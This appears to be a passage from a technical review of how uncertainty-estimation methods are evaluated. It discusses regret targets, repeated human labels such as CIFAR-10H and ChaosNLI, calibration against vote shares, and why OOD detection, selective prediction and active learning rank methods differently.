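Even perfect epistemic uncertainty would detect the matched red wines poorly. The true posterior variance separates them from the white wines with an AUROC of only 0.64, whereas a classifier trained on wine colour achieves 0.95. A method can therefore score worse on this test because its uncertainty is accurate. Wizgall and colleagues acknowledge that one pair of wines illustrates the problem but doesn't establish how common it is.

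### The dispute over realised regret

Wizgall and colleagues reject realised regret as the target because a lucky guess makes it zero, but it is also the loss a user suffers beyond the unavoidable noise. Computing it requires only p*(y|x) and no prior, so Paplhám and colleagues can estimate it from repeated human labels.

Much of this disagreement disappears when one averages over many tasks. Suppose the learner who predicted 0.4 reports an expected regret of u, and an evaluator scores the report by its squared distance from the realised regret. Over the values of f that the measurement leaves open, the expected score is

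(u − 0.86)² + 1.22

The 1.22 is the variance of the realised regret and does not depend on u, so the best report is 0.86, the posterior expected regret, even though the evaluator never computes it. Reporting 0 scores better when the guess happens to be lucky but worse on average, with an expected score of 1.96.

This works only for comparing reports about the same prediction. If the learner had predicted 1 instead, the added variance would be 0.5, so methods with different predictions would start from different baselines. The realised regret is also a very noisy target for ranking inputs. If two inputs have posterior variances of 1 and 4, and a method predicts the posterior mean for both, the more uncertain input has the larger realised error only 70% of the time. Wizgall and colleagues found that all methods tracked realised regret poorly, but a method with access to the exact posterior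 would also have a limited correlation with it.

In a simulation, the posterior expected regret is therefore a better target than the realised regret, because it has the same average without the noise from chance. With real data, there is no agreed prior from which to compute it, so an evaluator who wants to measure regret has to use the noisier realised regret and average over many inputs.

### Do the results carry over to real data?

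A simulated benchmark might simply reward methods that resemble its generator. Wizgall and colleagues found some of this. Each family of methods ranked better when the functions came from a prior like its own:

| Family | Average rank with matching prior | Average rank with other priors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian-process methods | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Neural networks | 9.1 | 9.8 |
| Tree ensembles | 9.0 | 12.8 |

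The advantage is small for the first two families but nearly four places for the trees. A practitioner whose data have sharp thresholds could easily draw the wrong conclusion about tree ensembles from the overall ranking. The three priors are also less varied than they look, because the neural-network prior gives smooth functions and approaches a Gaussian process as the network gets wider. Two of the three priors therefore favour similar methods. Still, the same three methods were at the top and the same two at the bottom under every prior, so the extremes of the ranking are more trustworthy than its middle.

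The benchmark's neural-network prior had only 50 hidden units because sampling the posterior of a larger network takes too much computation. Larger networks might produce rougher functions. All the tasks are regression on tables with 4 to 21 inputs, and the noise is always normally distributed, as most of the methods assume. Real outcomes often include outliers or measurement errors that violate this assumption. The benchmark does not show whether the ranking would hold for photographs or text.

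Wizgall and colleagues replaced the real outcomes in the tables with simulated ones. Training the same methods on the real outcomes and comparing their held-out scores would show whether the methods that do well on the simulated outcomes also predict well on the real ones. This would not test the epistemic estimates directly, but a sharp disagreement would be a reason to doubt that the simulation results carry over to real data.

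The retraining results have somewhat better support outside simulations, because the taxi data also showed deep ensembles missing the variation between datasets. But the ensemble's shortfall was much smaller there than on the synthetic curve, where its variance was only a sixth to a third of the reference variance.

The Neural Testbed also uses a known generator for classification, but its inputs are plain lists of numbers. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) uses realistic images based on ImageNet and on AFHQ, a collection of animal faces. The exact probability of every class is known for each image, so an evaluator can separate a network's regret from the noise in the labels. The paper finds that the regret keeps falling as a power law even when the total loss looks flat. This is easy to miss without the exact probabilities. If the noise contributes a loss of 1 and the regret halves from 0.02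 to 0.01, the total falls by only about 1%.

These probabilities give the true conditional distribution and therefore the realised regret, but they do not determine how uncertain a learner should be after a given number of training images. That would also require a prior over the possible relationships between images and classes.

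## Repeated human labels as an estimate of the true distribution

Nobody can compute p*(y|x) for an ordinary photograph, but evaluators can ask many people to label it. If n people answer and n_k of them choose class k, the estimated probability of that class is its vote share:

v_k = n_k / n

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan et al., 2022) states that this estimate assumes annotators draw their labels independently from a single distribution for each input. Under this assumption, the vote shares match that distribution on average and become more precise as votes accumulate.

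With v in place of p*, evaluators can compare a network's aleatoric estimate for a photograph with the entropy of the votes. They can also estimate the network's regret on that photograph, as Paplhám and colleagues did to rank fourteen uncertainty methods. The regret depends on the loss. If 90% of people say "cat" and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.55, its regret is 0.29 under log loss (with natural logarithms) and 0.245 under the Brier score. If the loss only counts misclassifications, the regret is zero, because "cat" is still the network's first choice.

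The same approach works for numerical labels, such as guesses of a person's age. Under absolute error, the best prediction is the median guess, and missing it by a given amount produces less regret when people disagree widely. If a network misses the median by five years and the guesses are normally distributed, the regret is 3.4 years when their standard deviation is 2 years and 1.0 year when it is 10.

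### Collecting the votes

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) describes CIFAR-10H, a dataset of 511,400 human labels for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Each of 2,571 online workers labelled 200 images, with an obvious image as an attention check after every 20. The researchers dropped the 14 workers who scored below 75% on these checks. Each image has between 47 and 63 labels.

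In *Is one annotation enough?*, Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2022) assembled the DCIC benchmark from nine real image datasets, including CIFAR-10H, and one synthetic dataset. Citizen scientists labelled the plankton, radiologists rated the quality of the MRI scans, and hired workers with expert knowledge graded injuries to pigs' tails. The last column gives the average share of votes that went to an image's most popular class.

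| Image set | Images | Average labels per image | Agreement with majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10H | 10,000 | 51 | 95% |
| Plankton | 12,280 | 24 | 93% |
| Turkey injuries | 8,040 | 15 | 92% |
| Treeversity#1 (plants) | 9,489 | 15 | 89% |
| Mouse bone | 7,240 | 15 | 85% |
| Benthic (sea floor) | 4,867 | 4.5 | 83% |
| MRI quality | 310 | 100 | 72% |
| Treeversity#6 (plants) | 9,826 | 35 | 67% |
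| Pig tails | 10,237 | 7 | 65% |

The APPA-REAL dataset pairs each photograph of a face with several people's guesses of the person's age. Paplhám and colleagues treat these guesses as a distribution over ages in whole years.

The main text dataset is ChaosNLI, which contains 100 human labels for each of 4,645 items. Nie, Zhou and Bansal introduced it in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020). About two thirds of the items come from the older SNLI and MNLI datasets. For these, annotators judge whether a statement follows from a short text, contradicts it, or does neither. For the rest, they choose which of two events better explains how a story got from its beginning to its end.

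Nie and colleagues controlled quality strictly because disagreement between annotators, the usual sign of careless work, was what they were measuring. They mixed in control items on which more than 95% of an earlier group had agreed. About 40% of applicants for the SNLI and MNLI items failed the entry test, and the researchers blocked another 14% for poor work on the control items.

### How common is disagreement?

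For most CIFAR-10H images, people largely agree with the original label. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) gives each image a score that rises as people favour other classes over the original label, and more than 80% of the images score below 0.1. But among images originally labelled "cat", the share of people who chose that label ranges from 4% to 100%.

ChaosNLI has much more disagreement, partly by design. Its SNLI and MNLI items were chosen because only three of the five original annotators agreed on them, and they make up about 15% of each source's development set. With 100 new labels per item, the majority answer changed for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. The votes on the SNLI items have an average entropy of 0.80 bits, about that of a 76–24 split. In a pilot with items on which all five original annotators agreed, the average was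 0.31 bits, about that of a 94–6 split. Error rates measured on ChaosNLI therefore don't apply to ordinary text.

### How precise are 50 votes?

The standard error of a vote share is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the true probability and n is the number of labels. For a true probability of 0.9, it is 0.04 with 50 labels and 0.14 with 4.5 labels, the average in Benthic.

These errors make even a perfect prediction look wrong. When they are small, the divergence of p* from the vote shares is approximately

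KL(v‖p*) ≈ ½ Σ_k (v_k − p*_k)² / p*_k

The squared error in the numerator averages p*_k(1 − p*_k)/n, so the sum averages (K − 1)/(2n) if K classes have a realistic chance of receiving votes. With 50 labels, a perfect prediction has an apparent log-loss regret of about 0.01 when two classes have that chance and 0.09 when all ten do. With 4.5 labels and two such classes, the apparent regret is roughly 0.1.

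The entropy of the votes is too low by exactly the same amount on average. Sampling noise therefore does not change the total expected loss, but it moves part of it from the aleatoric term to the regret term.

The extra regret is the same for every method tested on the same votes, so it distorts comparisons between inputs but not between methods. It is zero for a photograph that everyone would label the same way and large for one with several plausible classes, so a perfect network appears to make its largest errors on the most ambiguous photographs. For the Brier score, evaluators can remove the bias by subtracting (1 − Σ_k v_k²)/(n − 1) for each input, but no exact correction exists for log loss.

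The results in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) fit the formula well. A language model trained on ChaosNLI vote shares had an average divergence of 0.136 from the votes of all 100 annotators. When Kohli trained on 80 annotators and tested against the other 20 in a second experiment, the divergence was 0.171. The formula implies that, with three classes, the smaller test panel alone should add about 0.04, which is close to the observed increase of 0.035.

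A second panel of people can disagree with the first by more than sampling error. Nie and colleagues collected another 100 labels per item from new annotators for 200 items in each part of ChaosNLI. With K classes and n labels per item in each panel, sampling error alone should produce a divergence of about (K − 1)/n, or 0.02 for three classes. They measured 0.041 on SNLI items and 0.038 on MNLI items. The panels may really have differed, but some of the excess could also come from classes with no votes, which make the divergence infinite unless their zero counts are adjusted.

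### What annotators disagree about

Some items are ambiguous. One ChaosNLI text describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and annotators judged the statement that the person is falling to safety. Fifty said that it follows from the text and 50 said that it might or might not be true, a disagreement that more careful reading would not settle.

Carelessness also spreads the votes. The ChaosNLI annotators who passed the tests averaged about 92% accuracy on the control items. Up to 5% of the earlier group had legitimately chosen another answer on these items, so probably 3 to 8 votes in 100 on a clear item are mistakes. These mistakes would add 0.2 to 0.4 bits of entropy, which could account for most of the 0.31 bits in the pilot.

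The distribution of human labels also depends on the instructions. The two Treeversity sets come from the same collection of plant pictures, which volunteers tagged. For Treeversity#1, Schmarje and colleagues kept a person's answer only if it contained exactly one of the six possible tags, and for Treeversity#6 they accepted several. Average agreement is 89% in the first set and 67% in the second. A network's aleatoric estimate could therefore match the label distribution in one set and be far from that in the other, even though the pictures are nearly the same.

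Annotators also differ in expertise. Statisticians have long used models that estimate each annotator's error rate and infer a single hidden correct label. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) distinguishes inferring that label from estimating the distribution of human answers. Kohli warns that these models discard the information in how people disagree. These models are still better when a correct answer exists and some annotators know more than others.

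Much of the disagreement in CIFAR-10H comes from missing information, because the images are only 32 pixels wide. Peterson and colleagues considered the low resolution an advantage, since people make so few mistakes on sharp photographs that 50 labels per image would show little variation. As with the blurred photograph earlier, this disagreement counts as aleatoric only because the network is also given only those pixels.

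### Opinions are not outcomes

Even careful annotators with the same information may not vote in proportion to the true class probabilities. Suppose 70% of photographs with a certain blurry appearance show dogs, and every annotator knows this. If they are asked for the most likely class, they will all answer "dog". The vote share for "dog" is then 1.0 and the entropy is zero, so a network that correctly reports 0.7 appears underconfident.

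The difference matters most when a later test settles the answer. Suppose ten dermatologists examine photographs of moles, and biopsies later find cancer in 20% of the moles that six of the ten called malignant. For these moles, a network that predicts the biopsy result should output 0.2, while one that predicts a randomly chosen dermatologist's opinion should output 0.6. Measured against the votes, the first network has a log-loss regret of 0.38, although its forecasts of the disease are perfectly calibrated. If all ten dermatologists call a melanoma benign, their votes have zero entropy even though they are wrong.

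*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) treats expert disagreement about skin lesions as irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty and uses the opinion of a randomly selected expert as the target. That target is reasonable for a system meant to reproduce expert opinion but wrong for diagnosis, because a biopsy removes much of the uncertainty. The paper's skin-lesion label distributions also come from a model of which conditions dermatologists confuse, so those experiments compare networks with simulated opinions.

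APPA-REAL is designed around people's guesses of a person's age, and the median guess can differ from the real age. ChaosNLI has no later test to settle the answer, and Nie and colleagues want models to capture the inferences people actually make. Because human opinion is the target in this kind of task, vote shares are a much better reference here than in medicine.

### Why calibration against the majority fails

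Researchers usually reduce annotators' votes on an item to the majority label before they measure calibration. Baan and colleagues tested how this affects an "oracle", an ideal predictor whose probabilities for each ChaosNLI item are the vote shares of its 100 annotators. The oracle's top class is always the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%. Its average confidence on the SNLI items is about 75%, because people disagree, so its calibration error is 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model that was not trained on these votes, had a lower error of 0.14.

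The oracle could lower its error only by claiming more agreement than exists. Baan and colleagues therefore propose comparing predictions with the votes item by item, in three ways:

- The entropy error is the entropy of the prediction minus that of the votes. It shows whether the model is too hesitant or not hesitant enough, but ignores which classes it hesitates between.
- The ranking score is the share of items for which the model puts all classes in the same order as the annotators.
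- The distribution error is the total variation distance between prediction and vote shares.

They then applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a network's raw outputs by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. A T above 1 makes the network less confident. RoBERTa's majority-label calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distribution error fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. There were fewer very bad predictions, but also fewer nearly perfect ones.

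Baan and colleagues built two artificial predictors, each from 20 randomly chosen votes per item, to show what a good result looks like. The spread of distribution errors across items was almost identical for the two, with a divergence of 0.004. The divergence between RoBERTa's spread and theirs was 0.69 before temperature scaling and 0.61 after.

The argument against majority labels is convincing whenever the forecast is meant to describe how people would label an item. If the forecast is instead meant to predict the majority label, the oracle has enough information to be certain, so its 75% confidence is too low. Calibration error can still be used if it is computed against individual votes. Tao and colleagues draw one vote at random for each item, compute the error, and average it over 100 such draws. An oracle with 75% confidence then matches the drawn label about 75% of the time, so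 it is counted as calibrated.

Baan and colleagues also call their distribution error a proper scoring rule, but this claim is doubtful when there are few votes. With two classes, five votes per item and a true probability of 0.9, all five votes agree 59% of the time, so the prediction with the lowest expected distance from the observed vote shares is 1.0 instead of 0.9. With 100 votes the problem nearly disappears, but the Brier score is safer for a dataset with few votes per item, such as Benthic.

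### Verdicts that reverse

Several studies compared two versions of a network against both single labels and vote shares. In each row below, the first version has the lower error against single labels and the second has the lower error against vote shares, except in Tao and colleagues' experiment, where the order is reversed.

| Study | Versions compared | Error against single labels | Error against votes |
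| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kohli | Trained on majority labels / on vote shares | 0.036 / 0.098 | 0.090 / 0.031 |
| Tao and colleagues | Before / after temperature scaling | 0.033 / 0.011 | 0.063 / 0.096 |
| Peterson and colleagues | Fine-tuned on single labels / on vote shares | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.59 / 0.32 |

The first two rows give calibration errors, and the third gives log loss for one architecture, DenseNet. Kohli used ChaosNLI, and training on votes kept its advantage when the model was evaluated on votes from annotators who were left out of the training data.

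Tao and colleagues used an invented task with three clusters of points, in which annotators split 70–30 over the middle cluster. The majority label in that cluster is always the same, so temperature scaling gave T = 0.62 and made the network more confident about the points on which the annotators disagreed.

Fitting a temperature to single labels instead of vote shares does more harm when people disagree more. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, fitted one temperature to each and scored both against held-out votes. The single-label temperature was worse for all nine combinations of network and dataset. Its Brier score was higher than the vote-share temperature's by 0.002 to 0.003 on CIFAR-10H, and by 0.045 to 0.134 on ChaosNLI, where people disagree more.

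The ChaosNLI figures probably overstate the harm from single labels. Dogah fitted the temperature for votes on half of the ChaosNLI test items, but fitted the one for single labels on a separate validation set. In five of the six language comparisons, the temperature fitted to votes also had the lower calibration error against majority labels. One would expect it to do worse on that measure if the two temperatures differed only in the type of label. Part of the gap may therefore come from ChaosNLI's unusually contested items.

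Model rankings also change. On the MNLI items, Nie and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large had the highest accuracy against the new majority labels (64%) and DistilBERT, a smaller model, had the lowest (51%). But DistilBERT's predictions were the closest of any model's to the votes, with a divergence of 0.67 compared with 0.87 for RoBERTa-large. A baseline that gives all three answers equal probability had a divergence of 0.36, lower than that of every model they tested. A model may therefore need little more than low confidence to get close to the votes on such contested items.

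### How many labels are enough?

Tao and colleagues found that fitting a temperature to one randomly chosen vote per item worked as well as fitting it to the full vote distribution on all their benchmarks. Log loss is linear in the vote shares, so with enough items, single random votes give the same average loss as full distributions. This does not hold if the majority vote is used instead of a random one.

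Learning which items are ambiguous takes many more. Kohli trained models on subsets of the ChaosNLI votes and measured how much of the improvement from 100 votes per item each subset achieved:

| Votes per item | Closeness to vote shares | Correlation of model and human entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

The first measure depends mostly on the largest vote share, which can be estimated fairly well from a few votes. The second also depends on the smaller shares. By this standard, several of the DCIC sets have enough labels to compare average predictions but too few to identify reliably which images people find ambiguous. Kohli's results for smaller label budgets are also somewhat optimistic, because early stopping still used all 100 votes per validation item.

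## Detection, selection and abstention tasks as stand-ins

Few datasets have dozens of labels per input, so most papers on epistemic uncertainty instead test whether the uncertainty scores help with a practical task. In selective prediction, a model abstains on the inputs with the highest uncertainty scores. In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a high score marks an input as coming from outside the training distribution. In active learning, people use the scores to choose which examples to label next.

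Paplhám and colleagues compared these tasks with a fourth, the regret task, which checks directly whether a method's epistemic scores are high where its regret is high. Each task has a different best score:

| Task | What the evaluator needs | Procedure | Metric | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selective prediction | Labelled test inputs | Accept the inputs with the lowest scores | Average loss on accepted inputs, over all acceptance rates | Total expected loss |
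| OOD detection | Unlabelled inputs from two distributions | Flag the inputs with the highest scores | AUROC | Ratio of the two input densities |
| Active learning | A small labelled set, an unlabelled pool and a budget | Label the inputs with the highest scores, retrain, repeat | Test accuracy, averaged over rounds | Expected error reduction after retraining |
| Regret task | Test inputs with known true probabilities | Accept the inputs with the lowest scores | Average regret on accepted inputs, over all acceptance rates | Regret |

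### Why the best scores differ

Let A*(x) be the expected loss of the best possible prediction for input x, and E*(x) the regret. If abstaining incurs a fixed loss, a model should answer only where its total expected loss, A*(x) + E*(x), is lower. If abstaining instead means paying a fee to an expert who knows the true probabilities, the decision should depend only on the regret, because the expert can't avoid the loss A*(x) either.

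Suppose people split evenly between "cat" and "dog" on one photograph, and the network predicts the same split. Its expected log loss is 0.69 (with natural logarithms), all of it unavoidable. Everyone calls a second photograph a cat, but the network gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55, so its expected loss is 0.60, all of it regret. The best score for selective prediction ranks the first photograph for rejection before the second because its expected loss is higher, while the best score for the regret task reverses that order.

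A user might also limit both the average loss and the average regret, and want as many answers as possible within those limits. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best rule then accepts an input when

(1 − λ)A*(x) + λE*(x) ≤ τ

for some threshold τ and some λ between 1/2 and 1. Regret never has less weight than unavoidable loss, because it counts towards both limits. Selective prediction is the case λ = 1/2, and the regret task is λ = 1.

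The best score for OOD detection is p_ood(x)/p_id(x), the density of unfamiliar inputs at x divided by the density of familiar ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score detects more unfamiliar inputs at the same rate of false alarms. Neither the loss nor p*(y|x) appears in the ratio. If a new hospital scanner adds a faint border to every image, the border identifies those images perfectly, even if the network classifies all of them correctly.

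For active learning, let R(D) be the average loss over the whole test distribution after training on D. If there is only one label to buy, the best input is the one with the largest expected error reduction:

EER(x) = R(D) − E_y[R(D ∪ {(x, y)})]

Computing this requires retraining the network for every candidate and every possible label, and choosing a whole batch optimally is harder still. Researchers therefore often use the mutual information between label and weights, called BALD. When choosing a single point to label, it is the best score if the aim is to learn as much as possible about the weights.

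Paplhám and colleagues also built a one-dimensional regression problem in which the best score for each task has an exact formula, and used each score to select 20% of the inputs. The inputs selected for selective prediction were in a noisy stretch, those for regret were where the fitted curve was wrong, and those for OOD detection were in a stretch with little training data. The selections for selective prediction and regret shared 26% of their combined inputs, while those for selective prediction and each of the other tasks shared at most 1%.

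### Fourteen methods on four tasks

To see whether real methods are affected, Paplhám and colleagues tested fourteen of them on datasets with repeated human labels. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and the eight real datasets of DCIC, and age estimators on APPA-REAL. Every task used the same networks except active learning, which requires retraining. They measured regret against the vote shares and rescaled the areas for regret and selective prediction so that 0 is a perfect ordering and 1 a random one. The rescaling removes most of the advantage a method gets from predicting well.

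The table shows rank correlations between the resulting rankings of methods. The DCIC medians leave out three datasets on which two training seeds gave unstable regret rankings.

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10H | DCIC (median) | APPA-REAL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regret, two seeds | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Regret and near OOD detection | 0.18 | 0.21 (far only) | 0.64 |
| Regret and far OOD detection | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
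| Regret and active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Regret and selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

"Near" unfamiliar inputs, such as CIFAR-100 photographs for a CIFAR-10 network, resemble the training data, and "far" ones do not. With fourteen methods, a correlation below 0.53 is not significantly different from zero, so the low correlations are compatible with a modest true association, though they are still far below the agreement between two seeds.

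The higher OOD agreement on APPA-REAL depends on training the networks on the full distribution of guessed ages, as was done for the results in the table. When the networks were trained on the median guess alone, the correlations fell to 0.17 for near-OOD detection and 0.02 for far-OOD detection.

Individual methods moved a long way between tasks. These are some of the ranks on CIFAR-10H, with log loss for the last two columns:

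| Method | Near OOD | Far OOD | Active learning | Selective prediction | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep ensemble | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| DDU (density of internal features) | 2 | 1 | 13 | 5 | 5 |
| Evidential network | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| SWAG | 11 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Distance-preserving network | 12 | 11 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 9 | 13 | 14 | 3 | 4 |

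The evidential network ranked first with the rescaling because it was best at ordering its own errors. Without the rescaling, its area under the regret curve was the worst of all fourteen, 0.81 compared with 0.11 for SWAG, so a user who wants little regret on accepted inputs would choose SWAG.

The regret ranking also depends on the loss. The evidential network ranks first under log loss but thirteenth under the Brier score, and the two rankings correlate at only 0.42. When the loss counts only misclassifications, the regret ranking agrees better with the ranking by near OOD detection (0.53) than with the regret ranking under log loss (0.44).

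### When abstention can replace regret

Selective prediction and the regret task have different goals, but they give similar results on CIFAR-10H because of the data. Regret makes up about 69% of the networks' expected loss, and total loss and regret put the test images in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99, so a score that orders the images well by one also orders them well by the other.

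This changes when networks are trained on full vote distributions instead of majority labels. On DCIC, the median share of regret in the total loss fell from 59% to 37%, and the correlation between total loss and regret fell from 0.95 to 0.76. On Treeversity#6, the plant pictures with several accepted tags, regret made up 23% of the loss. The rankings of methods by the two tasks correlated at 0.25, down from 0.98 with majority labels, although the rankings from two seeds of the regret task still correlated at 0.82.

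Selective prediction is a convenient substitute for the regret task because it needs only one label per test input. However, it is least reliable when a network already predicts the true probabilities well, and an evaluator can't easily tell whether the network does so without repeated labels.

### Why the true regret chooses poor labels

In active learning, a perfect epistemic score can choose worse examples to label than standard scores do. DCIC has vote shares for the training images too, so Paplhám and colleagues could use the current network's true regret as the perfect score when deciding which images to label next. Standard scores from the same network, such as the entropy of its prediction, did better than the true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons. Compared with random selection, choosing by true regret kept accuracy within 3% when the new labels were full vote distributions, and gave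 results from 7.4% worse to 0.5% better when they were majority labels.

A label is worth collecting if it improves predictions on many other inputs. A photograph that resembles nothing else can have high regret, but its label corrects only that one prediction. A single label may also do little for an ambiguous photograph. Suppose people split evenly between "cat" and "dog" on a photograph to which the network gives a 99% probability of "cat". The regret is high, at 1.61, but the network cannot learn the 50–50 split from one label.

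The result does not hold on APPA-REAL, where choosing examples to label by their true regret reduced test error compared with random selection, by 2.8% when the new labels were full distributions and by 7.5% when they were single ages. With single ages, true regret also beat the method's own epistemic estimate for ten of the fourteen methods. Regret can therefore be a useful guide to labelling, but active-learning performance does not measure how well a method estimates it.

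Another comparison shows that the task mainly rewards low average regret in the retrained networks. Paplhám and colleagues ran 31 selection rules on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network. Under the Brier score, a rule's result had a correlation of 0.98 with how small that average regret was, but only 0.47 with how well an epistemic estimate ordered the regret. The ranking of the fourteen methods is also confounded because most of them retrain their own kind of network, so a method can score badly simply because it learns poorly from a few thousand labels.

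### What OOD detectors measure

A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns features that separate cats from dogs. If an aeroplane shares some of the dog features, the classifier may label it a dog with high confidence. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that better scores cannot fix OOD detection with such a classifier, because uncertainty about an input's label differs from uncertainty about where the input came from.

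A network's uncertainty about labels can be high for familiar images and low for unfamiliar ones. ImageNet photographs that contain several objects are familiar, but networks are rightly uncertain about their labels. Common uncertainty scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Li and colleagues tested fourteen ImageNet models with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. At that threshold, scores based on the class outputs also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar images on average.

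Measuring distance between internal features instead of label uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. In one test, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks had not been trained to distinguish cats from dogs, and a standard distance score detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Li and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on features of both familiar and unfamiliar images to estimate the best possible performance of any feature-based detector. Even with a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, the AUROC on a hard set of unfamiliar images was below 0.95.

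They also argue against epistemic uncertainty because it vanishes as familiar data accumulate and the posterior over the weights contracts, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In their demonstration, a Bayesian output layer on fixed features became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as it received more data.

This is convincing for a model with a fixed set of weights that the familiar data can determine, but less so for more flexible models. For example, a Gaussian process whose correlations fade with distance remains uncertain far from its data, however many familiar examples it was trained on. Low uncertainty on an unfamiliar input can also be correct for users who care about regret, because a model may have learned a rule that still holds there.

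Modelling the inputs themselves does not provide the density ratio either. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs are normally distributed with variance 1 and means of 0 and 2 respectively. A correct model of the familiar inputs flags values far from 0 on either side, for an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model that centres the familiar inputs on a very large negative value flags the largest values first and achieves 0.92.

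If the unfamiliar inputs are corrupted versions of familiar ones, good detection can conflict with good prediction. Li and colleagues point out that designers build networks so that their outputs barely change under such corruptions. Training a network to be uncertain on a set of outliers improved detection on most benchmarks with new classes, but reduced accuracy on shifted images by more than 10%. Similarly, HMC was better at detection than a deep ensemble but less accurate on corrupted images.

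Mistakes in building a benchmark can also affect the results. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" set contained a class from the training data. Fixing this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

For these reasons, the AUROC for OOD detection is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty in the sense of regret. In the matched wines example, even the true posterior variance was a poor detector of unfamiliar wines. OOD detection can still be a suitable test for someone who needs a detector.

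### Specialised methods for different tasks

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested nineteen methods on thirteen tasks, using ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and found that no method was best on every task. For methods that produce a second-order distribution, they tried up to fourteen ways of turning that distribution into a single score and kept the best one for each task.

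On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis method, which measures distance between internal features, was best at detecting corrupted images. But its developers' procedure includes tuning on unfamiliar data, in this case images corrupted as severely as the test images, and its advantage vanished at the next severity level. It was also useless for finding images that people disagreed about or images that the network misclassified.

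Evidential methods were best at telling correct predictions from errors, but they lost that advantage in selective prediction because their accuracy was lower. The Laplace approximation was among the best calibrated methods but no better than an ordinary network at ranking errors. The methods differed little in selective prediction, where all except Mahalanobis had an area under the accuracy curve above 0.91. Across methods, OOD detection performance correlated only weakly with seven other metrics, with coefficients from −0.27 to 0.24.

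The results also varied between datasets. For nine of the thirteen tasks, the rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation below 0.5. DDU was the worst detector of corrupted ImageNet images, but the best at far OOD detection in Paplhám and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. The low agreement between tasks on CIFAR-10H is therefore not a precise estimate of the agreement on larger datasets, even though both studies support the same conclusion.

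### Do correlated estimates show failure?

Many methods are meant to estimate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. Mucsányi and colleagues found that the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99 on ImageNet for all twelve methods they could check. They concluded that the usual formulas fail to separate the two kinds.

Some correlation between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet and so harder to learn. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this unavoidable correlation by comparing the entropy of human labels with the networks' epistemic estimates, and found it was at most 0.45. They also showed that low correlation is possible, since an ordinary network's uncertainty and the Mahalanobis score had a correlation of 0.15.

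Paplhám and colleagues object that the true quantities can themselves be strongly correlated. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation between the unavoidable loss and the regret was 0.87 under log loss. On the DCIC datasets, it ranged from −0.16 to 0.62 for networks trained on vote distributions. Training on majority labels instead raised the correlation on every DCIC dataset, probably because such networks become confident about images on which people disagree.

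The correlations of 0.45 and 0.87 are hard to compare. The first comes from ImageNet and uses the networks' own epistemic estimates, whose quality is in dispute. Noise in those estimates would lower the correlation. The second uses actual regret, but for small photographs and networks trained on single labels. Neither is the true correlation on ImageNet. A correlation of 0.9 between estimates could be about right for CIFAR-10H and badly wrong for the pig-tail images in DCIC, where the true correlation was −0.16.

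The correlation between a method's two estimates can be a misleading guide to its performance. On CIFAR-10H, the evidential network's estimates had a correlation of 0.999, so they were practically the same, yet of all fourteen methods it came closest to the best possible trade-offs between coverage, loss and regret. Separate estimates add little when the true quantities rank images almost identically.

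Two other results are better evidence that current methods fail to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Under log loss, the aleatoric estimate ranked CIFAR-10H images by regret better than the epistemic estimate did for thirteen of the fourteen methods. On the pig-tail images and Treeversity#6, where separate estimates could have helped, the best weighted combination of a method's two estimates came only 4% and 9% closer to the optimum than its best single estimate. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore seem right that the separation mostly fails, but high correlation alone does not show it.

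### Grading uncertainty by the decision

If different tasks need different scores, one response is to start from the task. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, define the uncertainty of a belief p about an unknown z as the expected loss of the best action under that belief:

h[p] = min_a E_{z∼p}[ℓ(a, z)]

Under squared loss, the best action is to report the mean, and h is the variance. Under log loss, the best action is to report p itself, and h is the entropy. The user's loss therefore determines the uncertainty measure.

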